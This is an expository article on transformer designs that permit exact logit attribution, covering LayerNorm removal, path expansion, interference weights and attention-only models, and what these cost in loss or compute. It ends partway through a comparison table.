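# Transformer architectures built for exact attribution, and what they cost in capability

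## What exact attribution means and how its cost is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in a text and gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out which words of the text, parts of the network and learned concepts contributed to those scores. With an ordinary transformer, researchers mostly approximate the answer by applying separate tools after training. Some have instead changed the network itself so that each score can be written algebraically as an exact sum of contributions from named parts. This is called exact attribution. Designing a network this way usually restricts what it can compute or makes it slower. The capability or computing power that a developer gives up for exact attribution is called the interpretability tax.

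### From tokens to scores

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. Its embedding matrix holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the model first looks up the vector of every token in the text. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer of the model then adds something to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream.

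Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions through attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head does two separate jobs. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors up to and including that position, and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to one. It also multiplies each of those vectors by a fixed matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the stream. The MLP handles each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices could be replaced by one. The function's outputs are the layer's neurons.

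Modern transformers normalise the vector before each part. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalisation keeps training stable. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so whatever one head adds to the stream changes the scale of everything else in it.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since every head and every MLP has only added to the stream, and since unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the logit splits into pieces. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

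logit = embedding's share + sum of the heads' shares + sum of the MLPs' shares

where a component's share is its output vector multiplied by the unembedding column for the token in question. Their equation leaves out the final normalisation. LayerNorm behaves like a linear step, they note, only if one treats its standard deviation as a constant.

### When credit divides and when it does not

An attribution assigns a share of the output to an input token, a component, a weight or a concept. An exact decomposition is an algebraic identity that expresses the output as a sum of such shares. The simplest case is a linear model, such as y = 2x₁ + 3x₂. If x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the output is 11, with 8 coming from the first input and 3 from the second. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by exactly 8, so the effect of removing the input equals its share, and this holds for any input values.

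If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the product y = x₁x₂ is 12. Removing either input brings the output to zero, so each seems to contribute 12, and the shares add up to 24. Gradient × input, a common method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, also gives 12 and 12. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages their effects, which gives 6 and 6. Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight line from a reference point to the actual input, also gives 6 and 6 if the line starts from zero. If it starts from x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output changes by 11, and the shares are 5 and 6. Shares can therefore add up exactly and still depend on a choice made by the analyst, such as the reference point, that is not part of the model.

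One solution is to credit the product to the pair of inputs. Statisticians do this in a family of additive models, which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces from the 1980s to recent neural versions. The basic kind sums one function per input, and an extension adds a separate function for each chosen pair. The sum stays exact, but neither input gets its own share of the pair's contribution.

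Transformers often multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. In attention, both the weight and the vector it multiplies depend on the tokens. Many recent MLPs multiply two projections of the same vector, using one as a gate on the other. Normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on every component.

Removing a token from a language model's input is also difficult because something has to replace it. If the model never saw that replacement during training, the change in its output partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar input. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore ask that a faithful attribution predict what an intervention will do, and that training have covered that kind of intervention.

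### Five questions for every design

The word "exact" covers a wide range of guarantees. Five questions separate them.

1. What is exact? The identity may cover a whole network, one layer, or only the last step before the logits. It may also owe its exactness to bookkeeping. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, write a logit as a sum of concept contributions plus a residual, the part that no concept accounts for. That equation balances however large the residual is, so one has to ask how large it is. It also leaves open how the earlier layers arrived at the concepts.

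2. Does it hold for the weights alone, or only for one input with some quantities frozen? In the linear example the coefficient 2 applies to every input. The sum over heads and MLPs uses the attention weights and the normalisation scale that arose on one particular text. It accounts for that output. Change a word, and the frozen quantities change as well, so the old shares need not predict the new result.

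3. How many terms are in the sum? Consider a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Counted by component, a logit has 157 terms: 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embedding. Leave out the MLPs and count by path instead, where a path goes through one head or straight past at each layer, and there are 13¹², about 23 trillion. Both sums are exact, given fixed attention weights and scales. Products multiply terms in the same way: 1,000 inputs have 500,500 pairwise products, squares included. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of simpler models, reports this trade directly: extending a linear model's inputs raised accuracy and made the number of terms explode.

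4. Do the terms mean anything to a person? Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept with the label "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution can be perfectly correct while its label misleads. No accepted yardstick exists here. Gao, Meng and colleagues complain that researchers fall back on proxies such as sparsity, which do not reliably track what people understand.

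5. What does it cost? The answer depends heavily on what the experimenter holds equal, as the last part of this section explains.

### Why change the architecture at all

Much of the trouble with finished models comes from superposition, the storage of more features than a vector has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the standard demonstration, uses a small network that compresses *n* features into *m* dimensions and then approximately reconstructs them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that in this network up to *m* features can have directions at right angles to one another, but with more features some directions must overlap. For example, suppose three features in a plane have unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the network recovers the values 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct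 1, 0, 0. If the first two are both active with strength 1, it recovers only ½ for each. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, and the 2022 experiments found that the number of extra features grows as features become rarer. This means that even when a sum over neurons or vector entries gives an exact attribution, each term blends several unrelated features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt to undo superposition in a trained model. It is a separate network that expands the model's activation vector into a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Researchers have used SAEs to find features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But the rebuilt vector differs from the original, so any account in terms of SAE features must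 either ignore the error or include it as an unexplained term. Madsen and colleagues also cite findings that SAEs trained from different random seeds produced different feature sets, and that random baselines matched trained SAEs on some standard tests.

These weaknesses are the main argument for building the structure in from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a circuit, the subset of a model's parts that carries out one behaviour, is drawn in terms of features learned afterwards, it may reflect the chosen features as much as the model's own mechanism. Madsen and colleagues, who have a product to defend, go further and argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to have parts that an explanation could use. Post-hoc tools still have one large advantage, which is that an SAE leaves the model as capable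 as it was, while a new architecture requires a new model that may be less capable.

### Measuring the cost

Researchers usually measure a language model's quality by its loss on unseen text. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and an extra 0.1 nats lowers that probability by about a tenth. Comparing two models' losses makes sense only if both use the same tokens, test data and method of estimating loss. The comparison also needs a rule for choosing which models to compare.

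The simplest rule for comparing models is to match their number of parameters, the adjustable weights, but the result depends on which weights are counted. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and made them wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. The wider models had lower loss and simpler circuits. A count of nonzero weights doesn't register the extra width, but hardware built for dense blocks of numbers gains little from scattered zeros. The same researchers estimate that training and running their models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability.

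Another rule is to compare models with the same number of layers, which can make a design look worse than it is. With the usual proportions, where an MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the MLP holds about two thirds of a layer's weights. A transformer without MLPs therefore has about a third of the layer weights of a standard model with as many layers, and some of its higher loss comes from being smaller. Tripling the number of layers restores the weights, but layers run one after another, so the deeper model takes longer to run. Parameter count does not measure this delay.

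Comparing models at equal training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, comes closer to measuring what a developer pays. For an ordinary transformer, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The same budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot of text, so researchers look for the best split. Madsen and colleagues trained four to six model sizes at each of several budgets, fitted a parabola to the losses, and took its lowest point as the best loss achievable at that budget. The result still depends on scale. Their design adds a library of concepts just before the output, and its size stays fixed as the rest of the model grows. The library makes up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale and about 4% at 8 billion, so it looks far more burdensome in a small experiment than in a large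 one.

Even at matched compute, a loss gap is hard to read, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The compute multiplier translates the gap: it is the number of times more training compute a design needs to reach the same loss as a standard model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, provide a worked case from another subject, the harm done by repeated training text. They fitted the losses of their undamaged models with

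L = 2.365 + K / C^0.317

where C is compute, K is a constant and 2.365 nats is the floor that no amount of compute would get below. Suppose a standard model ends 0.57 nats above that floor, and a redesigned model ends 0.65 above it with the same compute. The gap is 0.08 nats, under 3% of the loss. Solving for compute gives (0.65/0.57)^(1/0.317), or about 1.5, so the redesigned model has used half as much compute again as a standard model would have needed. In their own experiments, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that loss increases of 2 to 4% were equivalent to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute.

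The multiplier also has weaknesses. It grows rapidly as the standard model's loss approaches the floor. If the standard model in the example were only 0.20 nats above the floor, the same 0.08-nat gap would give a multiplier of about 2.9. The floor is also an estimate, which Chudnovsky and colleagues based on only six training runs. The direction of the ratio varies between papers too. *LeRoPE* (2026), on a new way to encode token order, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) both use multipliers to report savings, so a figure above one means an improvement. For an interpretable design, the ratio runs the other way, and a figure above one shows how much less efficient the design is than the standard model.

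A single multiplier can also mislead about larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The paper also found that the combined gain from the changes it tested was little more than a third of what multiplying their individual gains would predict. If penalties behave the same way, a developer cannot estimate the penalty for a design with two restrictions by testing each one alone, or assume that a multiplier from a small model will hold for a large one.

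## The additive residual stream and the normalisation that breaks its sums

An ordinary transformer already comes close to exact attribution, because a logit splits into one share for each component that adds to the residual stream. If x is the final vector and u the candidate token's column of the unembedding matrix, the logit is

u·x = u·e + u·h₁ + u·h₂ + … + u·m₁ + u·m₂ + …

where e is the embedding of the current token, each h is the output of an attention head and each m the output of an MLP. The dot means that the model multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

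This way of dividing a logit, called direct logit attribution, needs only one run of the model. Each component's share includes only its direct effect on the logit, so a head that mainly supplies information to a later MLP may have a share near zero, with its influence appearing in the MLP's share.

Suppose the embedding contributes 1.0, one head 2.5, a second head −0.5 and an MLP 1.0. These add up to 4.0, and subtracting the first head's output from x lowers the total by exactly 2.5.

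### How normalisation spoils the sum

But the model normalises x before unembedding it. Most of this step preserves the additive decomposition. Subtracting the mean removes the same direction from every vector, and the learned gains and offsets are fixed, so Elhage and colleagues fold these operations into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves division by the scale s, the vector's standard deviation, which varies between vectors.

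If s is 2 in the example, the logit is 4.0/2 = 2.0, and the shares become 0.5, 1.25, −0.25 and 0.5, which still add up exactly. Deleting the first head's output leaves 1.5 from the other parts. It also shortens the vector, so s falls too, say to 1.6. The new logit is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94, a drop of 1.06, although the head's share was 1.25. The other three parts have the same outputs as before, but the smaller divisor raises their joint share from 0.75 to 0.94.

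In general, if L is the total before division, c the deleted part and s′ the new scale, then

drop in the logit = c/s − (L − c)(1/s′ − 1/s)

The first term is the attributed share. The second depends on everything else in the vector, so for a minor component it can easily exceed the share.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the share attributed to that head. Over 1,000 sequences, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

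Researchers also test a head's importance by ablation, which means overwriting its output and running the rest of the model. The logit often drops by less than the head's share, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of it to LayerNorm. When every later component was frozen and only the normalisation scale could change, the model still recovered a significant part of the lost logit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied another source of self-repair, backup heads in later layers that contribute more once the main heads are gone. It found that the known backup heads kept about 81% of their extra contribution when the scale was held at its original value. Removing normalisation can therefore correct the last step of the calculation, but it won't stop later layers from reacting to a change.

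Some recent models also depart from the plain sum before normalisation is applied. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes large language models with several parallel residual streams instead of one. Each layer mixes the streams using a matrix of non-negative weights whose rows and columns each sum to one, so a component's contribution passes through every later mixing matrix on its way to the logits. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The departure may be modest in practice. According to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams* (2026), the mixing in one four-stream DeepSeek model happens mainly in the early layers, and layers 22 to 42 mostly carry each stream forward separately.

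### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

For most tokens, the scale that LayerNorm divides by varies little from one text to another. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) therefore replaces it with a constant, its average over a few texts. Dividing by a constant is linear, so it can be merged into the next matrix. GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the unembedding, and replacing them all at once damaged the model beyond recovery.

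Heimersheim succeeded by replacing them gradually while continuing to train the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The LayerNorms in front of the MLPs went first, followed by those that feed attention's comparisons between positions. Those that feed the vectors attention averages were more sensitive and went third, and the final LayerNorm went last. The first token of a text and the markers between documents have much larger vectors, so they kept a separate constant until near the end. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU.

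The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 nats on OpenWebText, against 2.966 for a GPT-2 Small with the same extra training and its LayerNorms intact. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was 29.5% against 30.0%. Heimersheim estimated that a 0.05-nat increase in loss is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. The model was meant to be better suited to research, and Heimersheim did not expect developers of production models to accept that increase.

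Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the procedure to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They kept updating each average until the replacement and added a penalty for tokens with unusual scales. An earlier version without the penalty had worked on the smallest model but not on larger ones.

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) replaced the LayerNorms together instead of one by one. Each layer outputs *g* times the ordinary normalisation plus 1 − *g* times a fixed rescaling, and *g* declines smoothly from one to zero during training. The table shows the two methods' loss on unseen OpenWebText, in nats, with the difference from ordinary fine-tuning in brackets.

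| GPT-2 size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Removal in sequence (Baroni and colleagues) | Removal together (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 (+0.067) | 3.069 (+0.056) |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 (+0.025) | 2.772 (+0.033) |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 (+0.014) | 2.623 (−0.001) |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 (+0.025) | 2.531 (+0.051) |

The penalty is small and does not clearly grow with size. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

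A few sequences can produce enormous losses that averages on familiar text don't reveal. On the Pile, the XL model of Baroni and colleagues had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but a handful of sequences raised its mean loss to 130 nats. In one passage of source code, the loss on single tokens passed a million nats. This is probably because ordinary normalisation shrinks even an abnormally large vector to a standard size, while dividing by a constant leaves it abnormally large. Removing the LayerNorms together avoided the most extreme losses, with a loss of 2.65 against 2.47 for ordinary fine-tuning, but that gap is still much larger than on OpenWebText.

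All the GPT-2 models were originally trained with normalisation throughout. Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories, fading normalisation out after an initial phase. The models without any normalisation had 0.8 to 1.8% higher loss. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that, at the scale of GPT-2, replacing the 25 normalisations of a trained model by fine-tuning raised its loss by only 0.009 nats, whereas a model that used a substitute for LayerNorm from the start ended 0.11 nats worse than the converted one. Normalisation seems to matter much more for training a model than for running it. None of these experiments used models with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

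Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final LayerNorm is the hardest to remove. Once the correct token has the highest logit, multiplying the final vector by any number above one makes the model more confident and lowers the loss. Training can therefore inflate the vector without improving any prediction. Normalisation cancels this inflation. To remove the final LayerNorm, they add a penalty that pulls the vector's scale towards a fixed target. Their most stable recipe keeps the final LayerNorm and removes the others. This captures nearly all of the speed gain, up to 18% faster text generation in a 30-million-parameter model. But it doesn't make direct logit attribution exact, because the final LayerNorm is the one that makes it inexact.

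### What removal changed for interpretability

In GPT-2 Small without any LayerNorm, the average error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to zero. The error is zero because the logit is now just u·x, so subtracting a head's output from the final vector changes the logit by exactly that head's share.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, another common method, more accurate. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, which runs a model on one text while copying in an internal vector from its run on another, to see whether the answer changes. Activation patching takes a separate run for every vector tested, so researchers often use attribution patching to estimate the result from the slope of the output at the starting point. Baroni and colleagues tried both methods on 480 sentences in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives something. The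 estimates were just as inaccurate without LayerNorm, which many had blamed for the errors. The errors probably come from the other nonlinear steps, in attention and the MLPs.

Removing LayerNorm also disabled a mechanism that the original model uses. GPT-2's last MLP contains a few confidence neurons, which write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Direct logit attribution therefore gives these neurons almost no share of the logits. But their outputs lengthen the final vector, which increases LayerNorm's divisor and moves all the logits closer together, making the model less certain. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the outputs of three such neurons with their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, this had no effect.

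The LayerNorm-free models are also overconfident. Removing LayerNorm raised the average gap between GPT-2 Medium's confidence and its accuracy from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the confidence neurons explains only part of this. The models also treat the first token of a text differently. Its vector normally grows to several times the length of the others, but without LayerNorm it stays at an ordinary length, and the proportion of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. The exact logit shares from a LayerNorm-free GPT-2 therefore describe a model that works somewhat differently from the original.

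### Exact sums from an unmodified model

An exact sum is also possible without changing the model. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) runs the model once and records its attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations. It then splits each vector in the stream into parts, such as one per input token, and passes them through the layers with the recorded quantities held fixed. This makes attention and normalisation linear, so each part can be processed separately. At every layer, the parts add up to the model's real vector.

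The MLPs need one more rule, because a neuron's activation is a single number produced by several parts. DePass divides the neuron's output among the parts with a softmax over their contributions to its input. Suppose one token contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1. The softmax assigns about 95% of the output to the first token and 5% to the second, even though the second lowered the neuron's input. Dividing the output in proportion to the contributions would instead give 200% and −100%. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

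The resulting scores are still useful. When Hong and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from prompts and ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model again, the probability of the right answer fell further than when they removed tokens chosen by gradient or attention methods. In another test, they added false statements to factual questions and used DePass to find the tokens that most activated a detector of untruthfulness. The false statements lowered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on one benchmark from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method, though the earlier method did better with two Qwen2 models on a different benchmark. These experiments test whether DePass picks out the right tokens, but they don't settle the harder question of whether the size of a share predicts the size of an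 effect.

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits a token's probability among the layers. Shares of the token's logit don't convert directly into shares of its probability, because softmax is nonlinear. Nguyen applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual vector after each of several chosen layers, which gives the probability the model would assign if it stopped there. The method then draws a path from a baseline vector, the average over the text's positions, through each of these residual vectors to the last one, and integrates the slope of the probability along the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral over each segment is the probability at its end minus the probability at its start. A layer's share is therefore the change in probability since the previous chosen layer, and the shares add up to the total change.

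In Nguyen's example, a small Llama model answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, which it produces as two tokens, "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", the shares of layers 12 to 16 are 0.025, 0.015, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.59. If Nguyen had chosen only layers 12 and 16, layer 16 would have received 0.975. A different baseline would change the first share. Nguyen acknowledges that the method also leaves out a layer's effects through later layers. Nguyen proposes checking the shares by disabling layers but reports no results.

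Nguyen's sum would still be exact if the path ran through random vectors, as long as it ended at the right one. Exactness by itself is therefore easy to achieve, and neither method reduces the model's capability. A changed architecture can provide a sum that depends on neither the analyst's choices nor quantities recorded from a particular run, which these methods cannot. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 achieves a small part of this, because the last step to the logits no longer depends on a recorded scale, but the attention weights and neuron activations still have to come from a run.

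### Interference weights

Some of the sums inside a transformer have coefficients that stay the same for every text. Without normalisation, the direct route from the current token to the logits is the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. This product is a table showing, for every pair of tokens, how much the first raises or lowers the logit of the second. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. Virtual weights exist between any two components connected through the stream. Path expansion, the basis of work on attention-only transformers, extends them to routes through heads.

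Because of superposition, a large virtual weight is not reliable evidence of something the model has learned. In the earlier example of three features squeezed into a plane, the virtual weight from any one of them to another is −½, even if the features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this effect in small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained the same network twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the other weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. These unwanted connections are called interference weights, and they either do nothing to help the model's predictions or make them worse.

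In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model, built at the AI company Anthropic, has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They rewrote its MLP as 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, which introduced a small error term, and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

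One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit belongs to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight raises the logit of "utions" every time "IN" appears, but other routes lower that logit enough that the prediction hardly changes. A table of the model's largest weights would be exact but would suggest a spelling rule that the model never follows.

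To tell useful weights from interference, the researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it changes the predicted probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put plausible capitalised endings at the top, with "T" first and "E" second. Size was a poor guide to usefulness overall, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, though, the largest weights did point to relevant outputs, namely Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

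It is not yet settled whether one can safely ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues lean towards thinking they matter little for judging what a model is trying to do, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny. The weights are part of the computation, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

Discarding virtual weights also simplifies the model less than one might hope. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights helped at least slightly, which leaves tens of millions of numbers to interpret in a single-layer model. The researchers doubt that a better pruning rule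 would change this much. They suspect that single tokens and their current features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if described in terms of, for example, languages or parts of speech.

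## Attention-only transformers

Apart from normalisation, an ordinary transformer layer has two nonlinear steps, the softmax that produces the attention weights and the activation function in the MLP. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs, so softmax is the main remaining obstacle to exact attribution. Elhage and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models of this kind and worked out from the weights how the models made their predictions.

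### Path expansion

Suppose one already knows the attention weights for a particular text. All that a head does with them is multiply vectors by a fixed matrix and average the results, so the whole layer is linear. One can write it as 1 + H, where 1 stands for the stream passing through unchanged and H for the sum of the layer's heads. With E for the embedding and U for the unembedding, a two-layer model computes

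logits = U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

Multiplying out the brackets this way is called path expansion, and each term is a route from the input tokens to the logits. UE is the direct path. It involves only the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". UH₁E and UH₂E each go through one head. In UH₂H₁E, a first-layer head moves information to a new position and a second-layer head moves it on. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it acts like a single head with its own attention weights and matrix.

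In a small example, each vector has one entry and each of the two layers has one head. An earlier token has the value 4 and the current token has the value 2. The first head doubles the values it moves. The earlier token can attend only to itself, while the current token divides its attention equally between the two. After the first layer, the earlier position holds 4 + 8 = 12 and the current position holds 2 + 6 = 8. The second head moves values unchanged, and at the current position it gives three quarters of its attention to the earlier position and one quarter to the current one. It adds 9 + 2 = 11 to the current position, for a final value of 8 + 11 = 19.

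Path expansion divides the 19 into 2 from the direct path, 6 through the first head alone, 3.5 through the second head alone and 7.5 through both. Grouping the paths by the token they start from gives 14 for the earlier token and 5 for the current one. Both sums are exact for these attention weights.

At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer, so the number of paths is (1 + heads) to the power of the number of layers. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths, of which one is direct, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. Twenty layers of eight heads give 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Only 12,321 of those go through two heads or fewer, and the average path goes through about 18. Grouping the paths by starting token reduces the sum to one term per token of text, but loses the information about which heads each path went through.

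### QK and OV circuits

Path expansion is more informative when one also multiplies out the matrices inside each head. The QK circuit determines where a head attends. The head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix and an earlier token's vector by a key matrix, and the dot product of the two results is the score that enters softmax. In the first layer, the vectors are embeddings, so one can compute a table of scores for every pair of tokens in advance.

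The OV circuit determines how a token affects the output logits when the head attends to it. It is the product of the embedding, the head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding. The result is a second table that shows how much each source token, if it received all of the head's attention, would raise or lower the logit of every possible next token.

For a one-layer model, these two tables for each head, plus the direct path's table, describe nearly everything the model does. The attention weights for any text follow from the QK table, so they don't have to be recorded from a run. The main complications are token position and the final normalisation.

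Together, the QK and OV tables list skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token jointly make some next token more likely. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", which helps predict "keep … in mind". The same head may also help predict "keep … at bay". But the QK table only shows that "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and the OV table only shows that "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay", so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights.

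"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that most heads in a one-layer model copy. By one measure, 10 of the 12 mainly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to, or of similar tokens. Some heads handled words that are tokenised differently with and without a leading space. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". On reaching "R", the head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

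With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The entries can't always be read in isolation either, since one head may have a weight near zero only because another head already has the same effect. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is fully understood, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

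### How induction heads emerged from the weights

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads receive a stream that contains the first layer's outputs. A first-layer head can affect a second-layer head's values, which produces the virtual heads in the path sum. It can also affect the second-layer head's queries or keys, which changes where that head attends.

To find these connections, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the output matrices of each first-layer head by the input matrices of each second-layer head and compared the size of the product with that of random matrices. The connections that stood out ran from one first-layer head to the keys of several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads, often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next.

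Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into "Durs" and "ley", and then "Durs" appears again. The steps are:

1. At the first "ley", the previous-token head adds information to the stream about the token before it, "Durs".
2. An induction head uses this information in its key for that position, so the key for "ley" effectively describes "Durs".
3. At the second "Durs", the induction head's query looks for keys that match "Durs". It finds the one at "ley" and attends there.
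4. The head's OV circuit copies, so the logit of "ley" rises.

Elhage and colleagues tested the theory on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, in which normal word statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places, as the theory predicts, and their matrices had the properties that matching and copying require. A later correction to the paper reported a bug in the calculation behind one diagram. The fix showed that two of the induction heads also draw on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, but the main connection was unchanged.

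The path sum also misses part of how induction heads work. When the model predicts the second "ley", the sum attributes the prediction to the first "ley", by way of the induction head. The first "Durs" and the previous-token head may get almost no share, although the induction head would not have attended to the right position without them. This is because they affect the attention weights, which path expansion treats as fixed.

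One can also expand the attention scores, ignoring normalisation. In the second layer, the query and the key are each a sum over 13 paths, so a score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms before softmax, and one group of these terms contains the induction mechanism. This works well for two layers. But in the last of 20 layers with eight heads each, a score would have 9³⁸ terms, about 1.8 × 10³⁶, and they would depend on the attention weights of all 19 earlier layers.

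Most of the two-layer model's 169 paths to the logits could also be set aside. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention weights, then reran the model while limiting how many heads a path could go through. The 144 paths through two heads, called virtual heads, had only a small effect on the loss. That left the direct path and 24 single heads to explain, and the second-layer heads mattered most. Elhage and colleagues warned that virtual heads could be much more important in larger models.

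### The price of removing the MLPs

None of this shows how much worse a model is without MLPs. Removing them changes the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the number of nonlinear steps all at once, so any single comparison is open to dispute. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan et al., 2026) therefore compares an attention-only model with three standard transformers, one matched on parameter count, one on training compute and one on number of layers.

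All four models used vectors of 512 numbers and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. They trained on 105 billion tokens, about one and a half passes through a synthetic collection of questions, worked reasoning and answers. The gap in the last column is how much higher the attention-only model's loss was.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Training compute per token (billion operations) | Loss (nats) | Gap (nats) |
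|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24.1 million | 0.40 | 2.069 | – |
| Standard, same parameters | 4 | 24.1 million | 0.20 | 2.065 | 0.0055 |
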